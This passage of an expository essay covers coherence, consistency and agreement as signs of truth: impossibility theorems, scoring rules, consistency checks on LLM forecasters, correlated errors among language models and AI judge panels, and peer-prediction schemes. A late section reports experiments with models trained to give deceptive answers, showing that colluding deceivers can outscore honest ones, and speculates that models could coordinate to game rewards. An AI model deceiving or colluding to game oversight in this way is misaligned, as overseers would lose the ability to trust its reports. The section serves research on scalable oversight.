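| Before the reports: none false | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| After the reports: all true, if *r* = 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| All true, if *r* = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Highly reliable sources rarely make two mistakes at once, so at *r* = 0.9 the main danger is a single false claim, which is more likely in the first set. At *r* = 0.5, two mistakes are quite possible, and the second set has a 0.70 probability of containing two false claims.

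Coherence is supposed to depend on what the reports claim, not on who made them, so a measure of coherence must rank the two sets the same way at every reliability. If it ranks the first set as more coherent, the ranking doesn't match which set is likelier to be true at *r* = 0.9. If it ranks the second as more coherent, the mismatch occurs at *r* = 0.5. Olsson (2005) points out in *The Impossibility of Coherence* that a measure could still rank the sets as equal. Bovens and Hartmann themselves suggest that some sets may not be comparable.

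Olsson's theorem concerns the most basic case, two independent witnesses who make the same claim. Each witness is either perfectly reliable, with probability *r*, or a guesser who asserts the claim with a probability equal to its prior probability, *h*. (This *r* is a probability of being reliable, so it isn't the same as Bovens and Hartmann's.) Once both have asserted it, its probability is

$$\frac{\left(h + r(1-h)\right)^2}{h + r^2(1-h)}$$

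As *h* rises from 0 to 1, this first falls and then rises, and it is lowest at *h* = *r*/(1 + *r*). An improbable claim can therefore end up more probable than one that started out likelier, because guessers would rarely all pick it.

For example, take two claims with prior probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. If each witness has a 5% chance of being reliable, agreement between witnesses raises these probabilities to 0.21 and 0.37, so the second claim is still more probable. If each has a 60% chance, agreement raises them to 0.97 and 0.94, so the first claim becomes more probable. Any measure that rates agreement on one of these claims as more coherent than agreement on the other will therefore favor the less probable claim at one of the two reliabilities. Olsson proves that every measure that makes any such distinction has this problem.

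Two measures illustrate the choice. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. For two identical reports it equals 1/*h*, so it favours the less probable claim, and it fails when reliable witnesses are rare. Another measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives the same score, 1, to every case of complete agreement, which is the only reason Olsson's theorem doesn't apply to it.

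The theorems rule out a connection between coherence and truth that holds without exception, but not a looser one. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which more coherence usually went with a higher probability of truth, for almost all the coherence measures that philosophers have proposed.

### Huemer's replies

Huemer later decided that his argument against BonJour had placed too strong a condition on the witnesses. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 article of the same name, he observes that conditional independence is only one way to rule out copying. A coherentist needs only that, once the first witness has asserted the claim, the second is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false.

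Agreement between two witnesses can support a claim even when neither is credible alone. Suppose each witness asserts the claim half the time, whether or not it is true. When it is true, they always do the same thing, so both assert it half the time. When it is false, they act independently, so both assert it only a quarter of the time. One witness's assertion doesn't change the probability of the claim, but if both assert it, its odds double, and a prior probability of 0.1 rises to 0.18.

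The odds also double if both witnesses stay silent. Huemer proves that this always happens under these assumptions, but no coherentist wants their silence to support the claim. Huemer therefore changes what it means for a witness to lack credibility. On the new definition, the claim's probability must stay the same when one witness asserts it and the other doesn't.

This removes the problem of silence, but it implies that the first witness has some credibility of his own, in the ordinary sense that Lewis had in mind. Before the visitor hears the second witness, he may expect either agreement, which would raise the claim's probability, or no agreement, which would leave it where it was. Averaged over both possibilities, the probability is already higher after the first witness's report alone.

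Huemer also objects to the impossibility theorems' assumption that coherence depends only on what the reports claim. If one witness tells a story twice, the content is the same as when two witnesses tell it once each, but only the two witnesses provide the kind of coherence Lewis described. Huemer's second objection is to what the theorems hold constant. If each claim instead keeps the same prior probability in both sets being compared, the proofs no longer work, and greater coherence on Shogenji's measure does make a set more likely to be true.

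These replies show that coherentism is compatible with probability theory, but they give no reason to think that actual witnesses or beliefs meet the conditions. Huemer (2006), reviewing Olsson's *Against Coherence*, had already written that it was unclear how a coherentist could justify the weaker assumption about independence. He still finds coherentism implausible.

### Why incoherent probabilities are never the best choice

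A much firmer result concerns probabilistic coherence. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 to a claim *A* and 0.6 to not-*A*. These add up to 1.3, when they should add up to 1. Taking 0.15 from each gives 0.55 and 0.45. Each pair's score is the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and the right values, which are 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better.

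| | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.55 and 0.45 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* is true | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.045 |
| *A* is false | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.045 |

The coherent pair does better however the facts turn out, so we can recommend it without knowing whether *A* is true.

To see why, we can plot the probability of *A* on one axis and the probability of not-*A* on the other. The truth is at either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between those points. The incoherent pair (0.7, 0.6) is off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.55, 0.45). Moving to the nearest point brings the pair closer to every point on the line, including the two points where the truth might be. By Pythagoras, the squared distance to each falls by the squared length of the move, which is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

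Bruno de Finetti began this line of work using squared error, and in 1998 James Joyce built on his work to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the axioms of probability. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves a general version for any finite list of claims. For every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores strictly better in every possible situation. No other set scores at least as well as a coherent set in every situation.

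The proof by Predd and colleagues covers every continuous *proper* scoring rule, meaning one under which people expect their best score from reporting the probability they actually hold. Squared error is proper. For example, someone who believes a claim to degree 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for writing 0.6 and 0.2425 for writing 0.65. Under plain distance, which is not proper, that person expects a penalty of 0.48 for writing 0.6 and only 0.47 for writing 0.65. The proof also assumes that the total score is the sum of separate scores for each claim. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later proofs that don't need this assumption.

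The theorem doesn't extend to yes-or-no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) discusses a lottery with one winning ticket. Anyone who believes each ticket will lose has inconsistent beliefs, since one ticket must win. But with 1,000 tickets, 999 of those beliefs are true. If a true belief earns one point and a false one loses two, the inconsistent believer scores 997, while someone who suspends judgement about every ticket scores zero.

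### Coherent and almost wholly wrong

Predd and colleagues' theorem guarantees that for each incoherent set of probabilities, at least one coherent set is more accurate, but most coherent sets do not have this guarantee. If *A* is true, assigning 0.05 to *A* and 0.95 to not-*A* is coherent but has a squared error of 1.805, about four times that of the incoherent assignment of 0.7 and 0.6.

With a larger set of claims, consistent beliefs can be even less accurate. Suppose the visitor is 99% sure that the five buildings went up in exactly the reverse of the true order, and gives the remaining 1% to the true order. Her probabilities for the ten claims obey every axiom of probability because they all come from one distribution over histories. But she gives 0.99 to each false claim and 0.01 to each true one, so her summed squared error is 9.80 out of a possible 10. Assigning 0.5 to every claim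 would have given an error of 2.5.

Inconsistency, by contrast, proves that something is wrong. A sheet that contradicts itself has at least one wrong mark, even if the visitor can't tell which. Probabilities can also be inconsistent. If the evidence supports some probability *p* for *A*, it supports 1 − *p* for not-*A*, so someone who answers 0.7 for *A* and 0.6 for not-*A* must be off by at least 0.3 in total.

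### Consistency checks on AI systems

This makes consistency useful for testing AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this use in their 2023 paper on superhuman models. Among other tests, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast future events and found that the models broke simple rules such as the one for negation.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) then tested whether such failures predict inaccuracy. They gave sets of logically related questions, covering ten rules of probability, to forecasters built on 2024 language models. They scored each violation by treating the forecasts as prices in a betting market and calculating the profit a trader could guarantee. A forecaster that gives a question a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6 would lose about 0.01, which they set as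 the threshold for failing. For our earlier example of 0.7 and 0.6, the loss would be about 0.095.

They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that they generated from news articles. Because all the outcomes were known, they could also calculate each forecaster's Brier score, which is its average squared error. A positive correlation in the table below means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

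| Check | What must hold | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Three-step conditional | The same with a third event | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | P(A and B) fits within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | P(A or B) fits within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
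| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks did best by far. One reason may be that they are harder to pass with noncommittal answers. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies seven of the ten rules, including the one for negation, but fails both conditional checks because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5.

The sample of forecasters was small, and Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on a general knowledge test, and got 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Overall consistency therefore predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than a test unrelated to forecasting did.

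Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues generated related questions, asked GPT-4o mini for forecasts on all of them, and replaced its original forecast with the one that removed the guaranteed profit from betting against inconsistent forecasts. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but did not reliably make them more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

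This is compatible with the accuracy theorem, which is about the total score for a set of related claims. If *A* is true, changing the forecasts for *A* and not-*A* from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.45 improves the forecast for not-*A* but worsens the one for *A*, so anyone interested only in *A* was better off before the change. The result is also a reason for caution about methods that optimise consistency directly, such as contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe to satisfy the negation rule, and internal coherence maximization, which can impose logical constraints on the labels it chooses.

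More recent systems still fail such checks, though to different degrees. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. For each of 160 texts that fitted one of three labels, they asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but Jev's were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would explain.

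Qwen's result depended on how Li and colleagues obtained the probability. When they read it from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next word, the average miss was 0.293, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model rejected both the statement and its negation. When they asked the model to write down a probability, the average miss fell to 0.122, and the errors tended towards accepting both. It is therefore hard to speak of a single probability that the model assigns to a claim. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up almost perfectly. This consistency removes one sign of error, but the probabilities would add up equally well if every answer were reversed.

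Another check is whether irrelevant context changes an answer. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a harmless sentence in front of each question. For example, they began an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace with a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. They sampled 30 answers with added sentences and 30 without, and measured how far the distribution of answers shifted.

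They then tested how well stability separated right answers from wrong ones, using a score that is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. Stability's average score over 16 models was 0.917 for simple arithmetic problems and 0.823 for short factual questions. The models' stated confidence scored 0.532 and 0.490, close to chance. But on high-school statistics questions stability scored only 0.597, so the models' wrong answers there were nearly as stable as their right ones.

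## Agreement among independent sources

If a model makes the same mistake every time, asking it again won't reveal the error. A second source might not share the mistake, so comparing their answers can reveal it without an answer key. How useful the comparison is depends on conditional independence, which means that once the correct answer is fixed, knowing one source's error doesn't help predict another's.

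### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first theorem about this in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it covers a majority vote between two options, such as guilty or innocent, and makes simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. If an odd number *n* of voters are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

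$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

As *n* grows, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards 1 if *p* is above one half and falls towards 0 if *p* is below one half. If three villagers are each right 60% of the time, the majority is correct with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. With 101 such villagers, the probability is about 0.98.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the two assumptions are in fundamental tension. The tension can arise, for example, if the villagers all grew up with the same stories. Suppose the stories are sound on four claims in five, and each villager has a 70% chance of being right about those. The stories mislead on the rest, and the chance is only 20%. Each villager is still right 60% of the time overall.

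| Number of villagers | Majority right, errors independent | Majority right, some stories misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

A large crowd is almost certain to be right about claims where the stories are sound and almost certain to be wrong about claims where they mislead, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. The visitor could restore independence by treating the two kinds of claim separately, but the villagers would then be competent on only one kind.

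### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A majority vote counts every villager equally. To give more weight to the better ones, the visitor has to find out who they are.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true value. Their model gives each observer a table of error rates, which lists the probability of each answer given each possible true value. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm then alternates between estimating the true values and the error rates.

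Suppose three villagers, Ana, Ben and Cal, are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, independently, and that each is equally accurate on true and false claims. The visitor knows none of these percentages. She gives them a list of 1,000 claims, half of them true. On average, all three agree on 510 claims, Cal is the odd one out on 230, Ben on 150 and Ana on 110. A simple version of the algorithm goes like this:

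1. Treat the majority's answer to each claim as correct for now, and score the villagers against it. Ana gets 89%, Ben 85% and Cal 77%.
2. Use these scores to calculate how probable each majority answer is. Where Ana disagrees with the other two, the odds that they are right are (0.85/0.15) × (0.77/0.23) ÷ (0.89/0.11), or about 2.3 to 1, which is a probability of 70%. Where Cal is the odd one out, the probability is 93%.
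3. Score the villagers again, this time giving partial credit. On each claim where Ana stands alone, she gets 0.3 of a correct answer and the others get 0.7. The new scores are 87.8%, 82.4% and 72.4%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores stop changing.

After five rounds the scores are 88.6%, 81.0% and 70.4%, and they keep moving slowly towards the true values. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure" in their abstract.

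No round makes the observed sheets less probable under the model, but the algorithm can still stop at an explanation that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. The starting point also determines whether the algorithm reaches the original model or the one with the labels swapped. By starting from the majority's answers, the visitor assumes that the villagers are usually right. Starting from the minority's answers would have led her to the swapped model.

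### Solving for three sources directly

With three sources we can skip the repetition and calculate the reliabilities in one step. We write a vote of "true" as +1 and a vote of "false" as −1, and write the correct answer *y* the same way. A villager's reliability *r* is the average, over all claims, of their vote times *y*, which equals the share of claims they get right minus the share they get wrong. Ana's reliability is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, Ben's is 0.6 and Cal's is 0.4.

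The visitor can't see *y*, but she can multiply Ana's vote $v_A$ by Ben's vote $v_B$ on each claim and take the average. Since *y*² is always 1,

$$E[v_A v_B] = E[(v_A y)(v_B y)] = E[v_A y]\,E[v_B y] = r_A r_B$$

The second step holds because Ana's errors are independent of Ben's and each villager is equally accurate on true and false claims. The average product for Ana and Ben is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. In terms of the sheets, they agree on 74% of claims and disagree on 26%, and the difference is 0.48. The products for the other pairs are 0.32 for Ana and Cal, and 0.24 for Ben and Cal. That makes three equations for three unknowns:

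$$r_A = \sqrt{\frac{r_A r_B \times r_A r_C}{r_B r_C}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8$$

The square root can be positive or negative because of the label swap, so the visitor again has to assume that the villagers do better than chance.

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to produce training labels from sources that are easy to obtain but unreliable. For example, an analyst looking for interviews with Bernie Sanders in television recordings might combine a face detector with a search for his name in the captions. The paper's program solves the equations for every suitable group of three sources and takes the mean or median of the results. On simple tasks, it estimated the sources' reliabilities 170 times faster on average than earlier methods, and the labels were at least as good.

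*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) combines many classifiers with a spectral method that takes each classifier's weight from an eigenvector. The weighted vote was typically more accurate than most of the individual classifiers, and it could give methods like Dawid and Skene's a better starting point than the majority vote.

Knowing the reliabilities doesn't always change the decision. When Ana disagrees with Ben and Cal, the odds that those two are right are 4 × (7/3) ÷ 9, which is barely above even. The visitor should therefore follow the majority, which is right 90.2% of the time, compared with 90% for Ana alone. But if Ana were right 95% of the time, the majority would be right 92.1% of the time, and the visitor would do better to follow Ana alone.

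### When one source copies another

Now suppose that Cal copies Ben's sheet, so both are right on the same 80% of claims. The product for Ben and Cal is 1, because they never disagree. Ana's product with each of them is 0.48. The formulas now give

$$r_A = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.48}{1}} = 0.48, \qquad r_B = r_C = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 1}{0.48}} = 1$$

A reliability of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of 74%. The estimator therefore rates both copies as perfect and ranks Ana, the most accurate of the three villagers, last. If the visitor weights the votes by these estimates, she will follow Ben's sheet on every claim and be right 80% of the time, instead of the 90% she would get by following Ana.

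More claims wouldn't reveal the problem. If Ben and Cal really were perfect and Ana really were right 74% of the time, they would produce exactly the same sheets.

The visitor could detect the copying with a fourth villager, Dora, who is right 70% of the time, independently of everyone else. If all four villagers erred independently, the visitor could split them into two pairs, multiply the two pairs' products, and get the same number however she paired them. But with Cal copying Ben, pairing Ana with Ben and Cal with Dora gives 0.48 × 0.24 = 0.115, while pairing Ana with Dora and Ben with Cal gives 0.32 × 1 = 0.32. Because the results differ, she can tell that some of the errors aren't independent.

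This check fails if all four villagers learned their history from the same schoolmaster and each forgot some of it independently. Every product then fits, because the votes are independent given what he taught. The visitor recovers how well each villager remembers the lesson. If the lesson was wrong on 60% of the claims, a villager with an estimated accuracy of 90% is right only 42% of the time. Other methods that rely on independence face a similar risk, including co-training, in which two classifiers label examples for each other.

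### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text, so they may make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar these mistakes are. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

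When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

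Models can make the same mistake without copying one another, because a question may have one wrong option that is much more tempting than the others. Familiarity can make an option tempting. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared how often people view the Wikipedia page of a person, place or thing with the probability that language models assign to its name. The correlation averaged 0.70 across 22 models. In the question sets the paper studied, the correct option was often less popular than the wrong ones. A shared mistake affects a vote in much the same way whether the sources copied it or all found it tempting.

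*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper takes as a sign that the models collectively know the answer. That interpretation seems generous, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

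Language models also make correlated errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

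### Panels of AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the output of other models, so shared mistakes also affect how they measure progress. A judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

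A panel of different judges is supposed to be more accurate than a single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to read two sentences and say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

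To express how much the judges duplicate one another, Kohli used a formula from survey research:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges can't raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, unless they lower the average correlation.

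| | Main task | Same task, other sentences | Choosing the likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted if judges erred independently | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

On the main task, the judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

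Choosing judges from different companies did little good, since the two judges in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Dawid and Skene's method was 70.7% accurate on the main task, worse than a simple majority vote, as we would expect from the copying example. Even weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires an answer key, raised the panel's score by only 0.2 percentage points.

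Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, and 2.0 on a separate test with definite answers. These judges are no longer the strongest models, but if more accurate models make more similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found, newer panels may be no more independent. Counting many answers from a single model as votes is even riskier, because the answers share that model's errors.

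### Surprisingly popular answers

Sometimes most people are wrong and a minority knows the right answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it is a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg.

Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't fix this, because those who said yes were about as confident as those who said no. But those who said yes thought almost everyone would agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority, presumably because they could see why others would make the mistake.

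Prelec and colleagues ask each person to answer a yes-or-no question and predict what percentage of people will say yes. They then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

They illustrate why it works with two imaginary questions answered by ideal reasoners. One is based on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which it is not, and the other on whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The votes and confidences are identical for both questions, so no method that uses only those could get both right.

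| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The theorem behind the method covers questions with two answers and an unlimited number of respondents. It assumes that each respondent has a piece of evidence, independent of everyone else's once the correct answer is fixed, and votes for the answer this evidence makes more likely. It also assumes that all respondents know how common each piece of evidence would be if each answer were correct. Under these assumptions, respondents on average underestimate the correct answer's share of the vote, unless everyone votes for it.

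An answer gets a larger share of the vote if it is correct than it would if it were wrong. Respondents who aren't sure whether it is correct predict something between those two shares. The correct answer's actual share is the higher of the two, so it must exceed the average prediction.

The respondents needn't be quite so ideal. If some people find the prediction too hard and write 50%, the result moves towards the majority's answer. The method depends more on people understanding how others think. Suppose 20% of the villagers have heard a false rumour that the inn is the oldest building, and expect 20% to say so, while everyone else expects 5%. The average prediction is 8% and the actual vote is 20%, so the rumour is surprisingly popular and the method picks it. And if nearly all the evidence is misleading, the method can only find the answer that fits it best.

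Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items. These included statements about state capitals, general knowledge questions, photographs of skin lesions for dermatologists to diagnose, and modern artworks whose prices people had to guess. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On state capitals it made 48% fewer, although every statement there named the state's largest city, so people had many chances to mistake the largest city for the capital. On general knowledge it made only 14% fewer. People had predicted a nearly even split on most of those questions, so the method had few chances to overturn a majority.

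The art study shows how a majority vote can be less accurate than the individual voters. Most expensive works look much like cheap ones, so people who are unsure sensibly guess low. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

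Later researchers tested the rule on football games, basketball games and US elections. It produced the most accurate collective predictions, but only when the people making them knew the subject. Others extended it to ranking several options and found that asking people for even a small amount of prediction gave better results than standard voting methods.

### Rewarding honest answers

The surprisingly popular rule is easy to manipulate. Someone who wants "yes" to win can predict that hardly anyone will say yes. In 2004 Prelec had already published a way to discourage this, the *Bayesian truth serum*. It pays people for accurate predictions and also pays them according to how surprisingly popular their own answer is:

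$$\ln \frac{\text{share of people who gave your answer}}{\text{average predicted share for your answer}}$$

The average in the denominator is a geometric mean. In the idealised Philadelphia example, "no" scores 0.62 and "yes" scores −0.19. People who believe that Philadelphia is the capital don't know these scores in advance. If everyone else is honest, they expect 0.01 for answering yes and −0.55 for answering no, so they should still answer yes. People who believe it isn't the capital expect −0.14 for yes and 0.32 for no. Each group expects to score higher by giving its real opinion, even though one of them is mistaken.

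Economists have since proposed many related schemes. Lehmann (2024) reviewed them and suggested that the simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

One family of methods, called *peer prediction*, pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's answers. The simplest version pays two people whenever they agree, so they can get paid for every claim by always writing "true". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that people who gradually adjust their answers towards whatever pays best typically drift away from informative answers and towards agreeing on uninformative ones.

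A better scheme subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. It pays two villagers when they agree on a claim, and charges them when one villager's answer to that claim matches the other's answer to a different claim. Suppose each villager is right 80% of the time and half the claims on a long list are true.

| What both villagers do | Agreement on the same claim | Agreement on different claims | Average payment |
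|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always write "true" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reverse every honest answer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Write "true" for odd-numbered claims and "false" for even-numbered ones | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) analyses a scheme of this type. Everyone giving empty answers is still an equilibrium, since nobody can gain by being the only one to change, but it earns them nothing. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proves a similar result for markets that pay traders according to later traders' forecasts.

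Reversed answers, another case of the label swap, are harder to discourage. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that, for a large class of schemes designed without information about how common each answer should be, at least one agreed way of relabelling the answers pays at least as much as telling the truth. When that information is available and there are two possible answers, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows that a slight change to the scheme can in general make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium.

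The strategy in the last row of the table is more worrying, because it earns a higher reward than honesty. The usual theorems exclude it by assuming that people base their answers only on what they privately believe. In practice, people could coordinate on anything they can all see, such as a claim's number or wording, and so could language models trained together on such a reward.

### Peer prediction with language models

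Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, which they call the expert, then estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert has read receives a score of

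$$\log P(\text{other answer} \mid \text{this answer}) - \log P(\text{other answer})$$

If reading the answer raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is ln 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the estimate to 0.1, the score is −0.69. The idea is that a participant who has solved a hard problem can often tell where others will go wrong, but one who has misunderstood it is little help in predicting a correct solution.

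If all the participants and experts share the same initial probabilities for everyone's answers, honesty is an equilibrium of this game, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with different initial probabilities, provided there are enough models and they all come from the same population. In both theorems, honesty means reporting one's own answer, so a model that believes a common misconception is being honest when it repeats it.

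In their training experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and nobody supplied correct answers. Training the model on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

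Peer prediction also worked when the deceptive models were 100 times larger than the model judging them. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the answer it reads, which widens the gap between helpful and misleading answers.

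Peer prediction was much less reliable at identifying correct answers. Its scores had a correlation with accuracy of about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The correlation also varied with the size of the expert. On individual questions, it was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. A developer would therefore need some labelled questions to choose a suitable expert, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

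The theorems consider only the case where one participant deceives while the rest stay honest. Qiu and colleagues ran a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, instructing one, two or three of the participants to deceive. A lone deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better than the honest ones. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest participants still scored better when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

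## Learning by predicting withheld data

Peer prediction rewards a source whose answers help to predict another source's answers. In self-supervised learning, the learner trains by predicting a hidden part of its data from the rest. The hidden data includes errors, but for some kinds of error, the best prediction of that data is also the best estimate of the truth.

### Two thermometers

Suppose the visitor hangs two thermometers side by side in the inn and reads both every morning. The true temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 20°C and a variance of 4. Each thermometer adds an error that follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, independent of the temperature and of the other thermometer's error. One morning the left thermometer reads 25°C, and she wants to predict the reading on the right one.

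She shouldn't predict 25, because a reading that high probably owes something to an upward error. The readings have a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from the temperature itself, so the best estimate of the temperature keeps four-fifths of the distance from the average: 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 24. The best prediction of the right thermometer is also 24, because its error averages zero whatever the left one reads. If *y* is the true temperature and $e_R$ is the right thermometer's error,

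$$E[x_R \mid x_L] = E[y \mid x_L] + E[e_R \mid x_L] = E[y \mid x_L]$$

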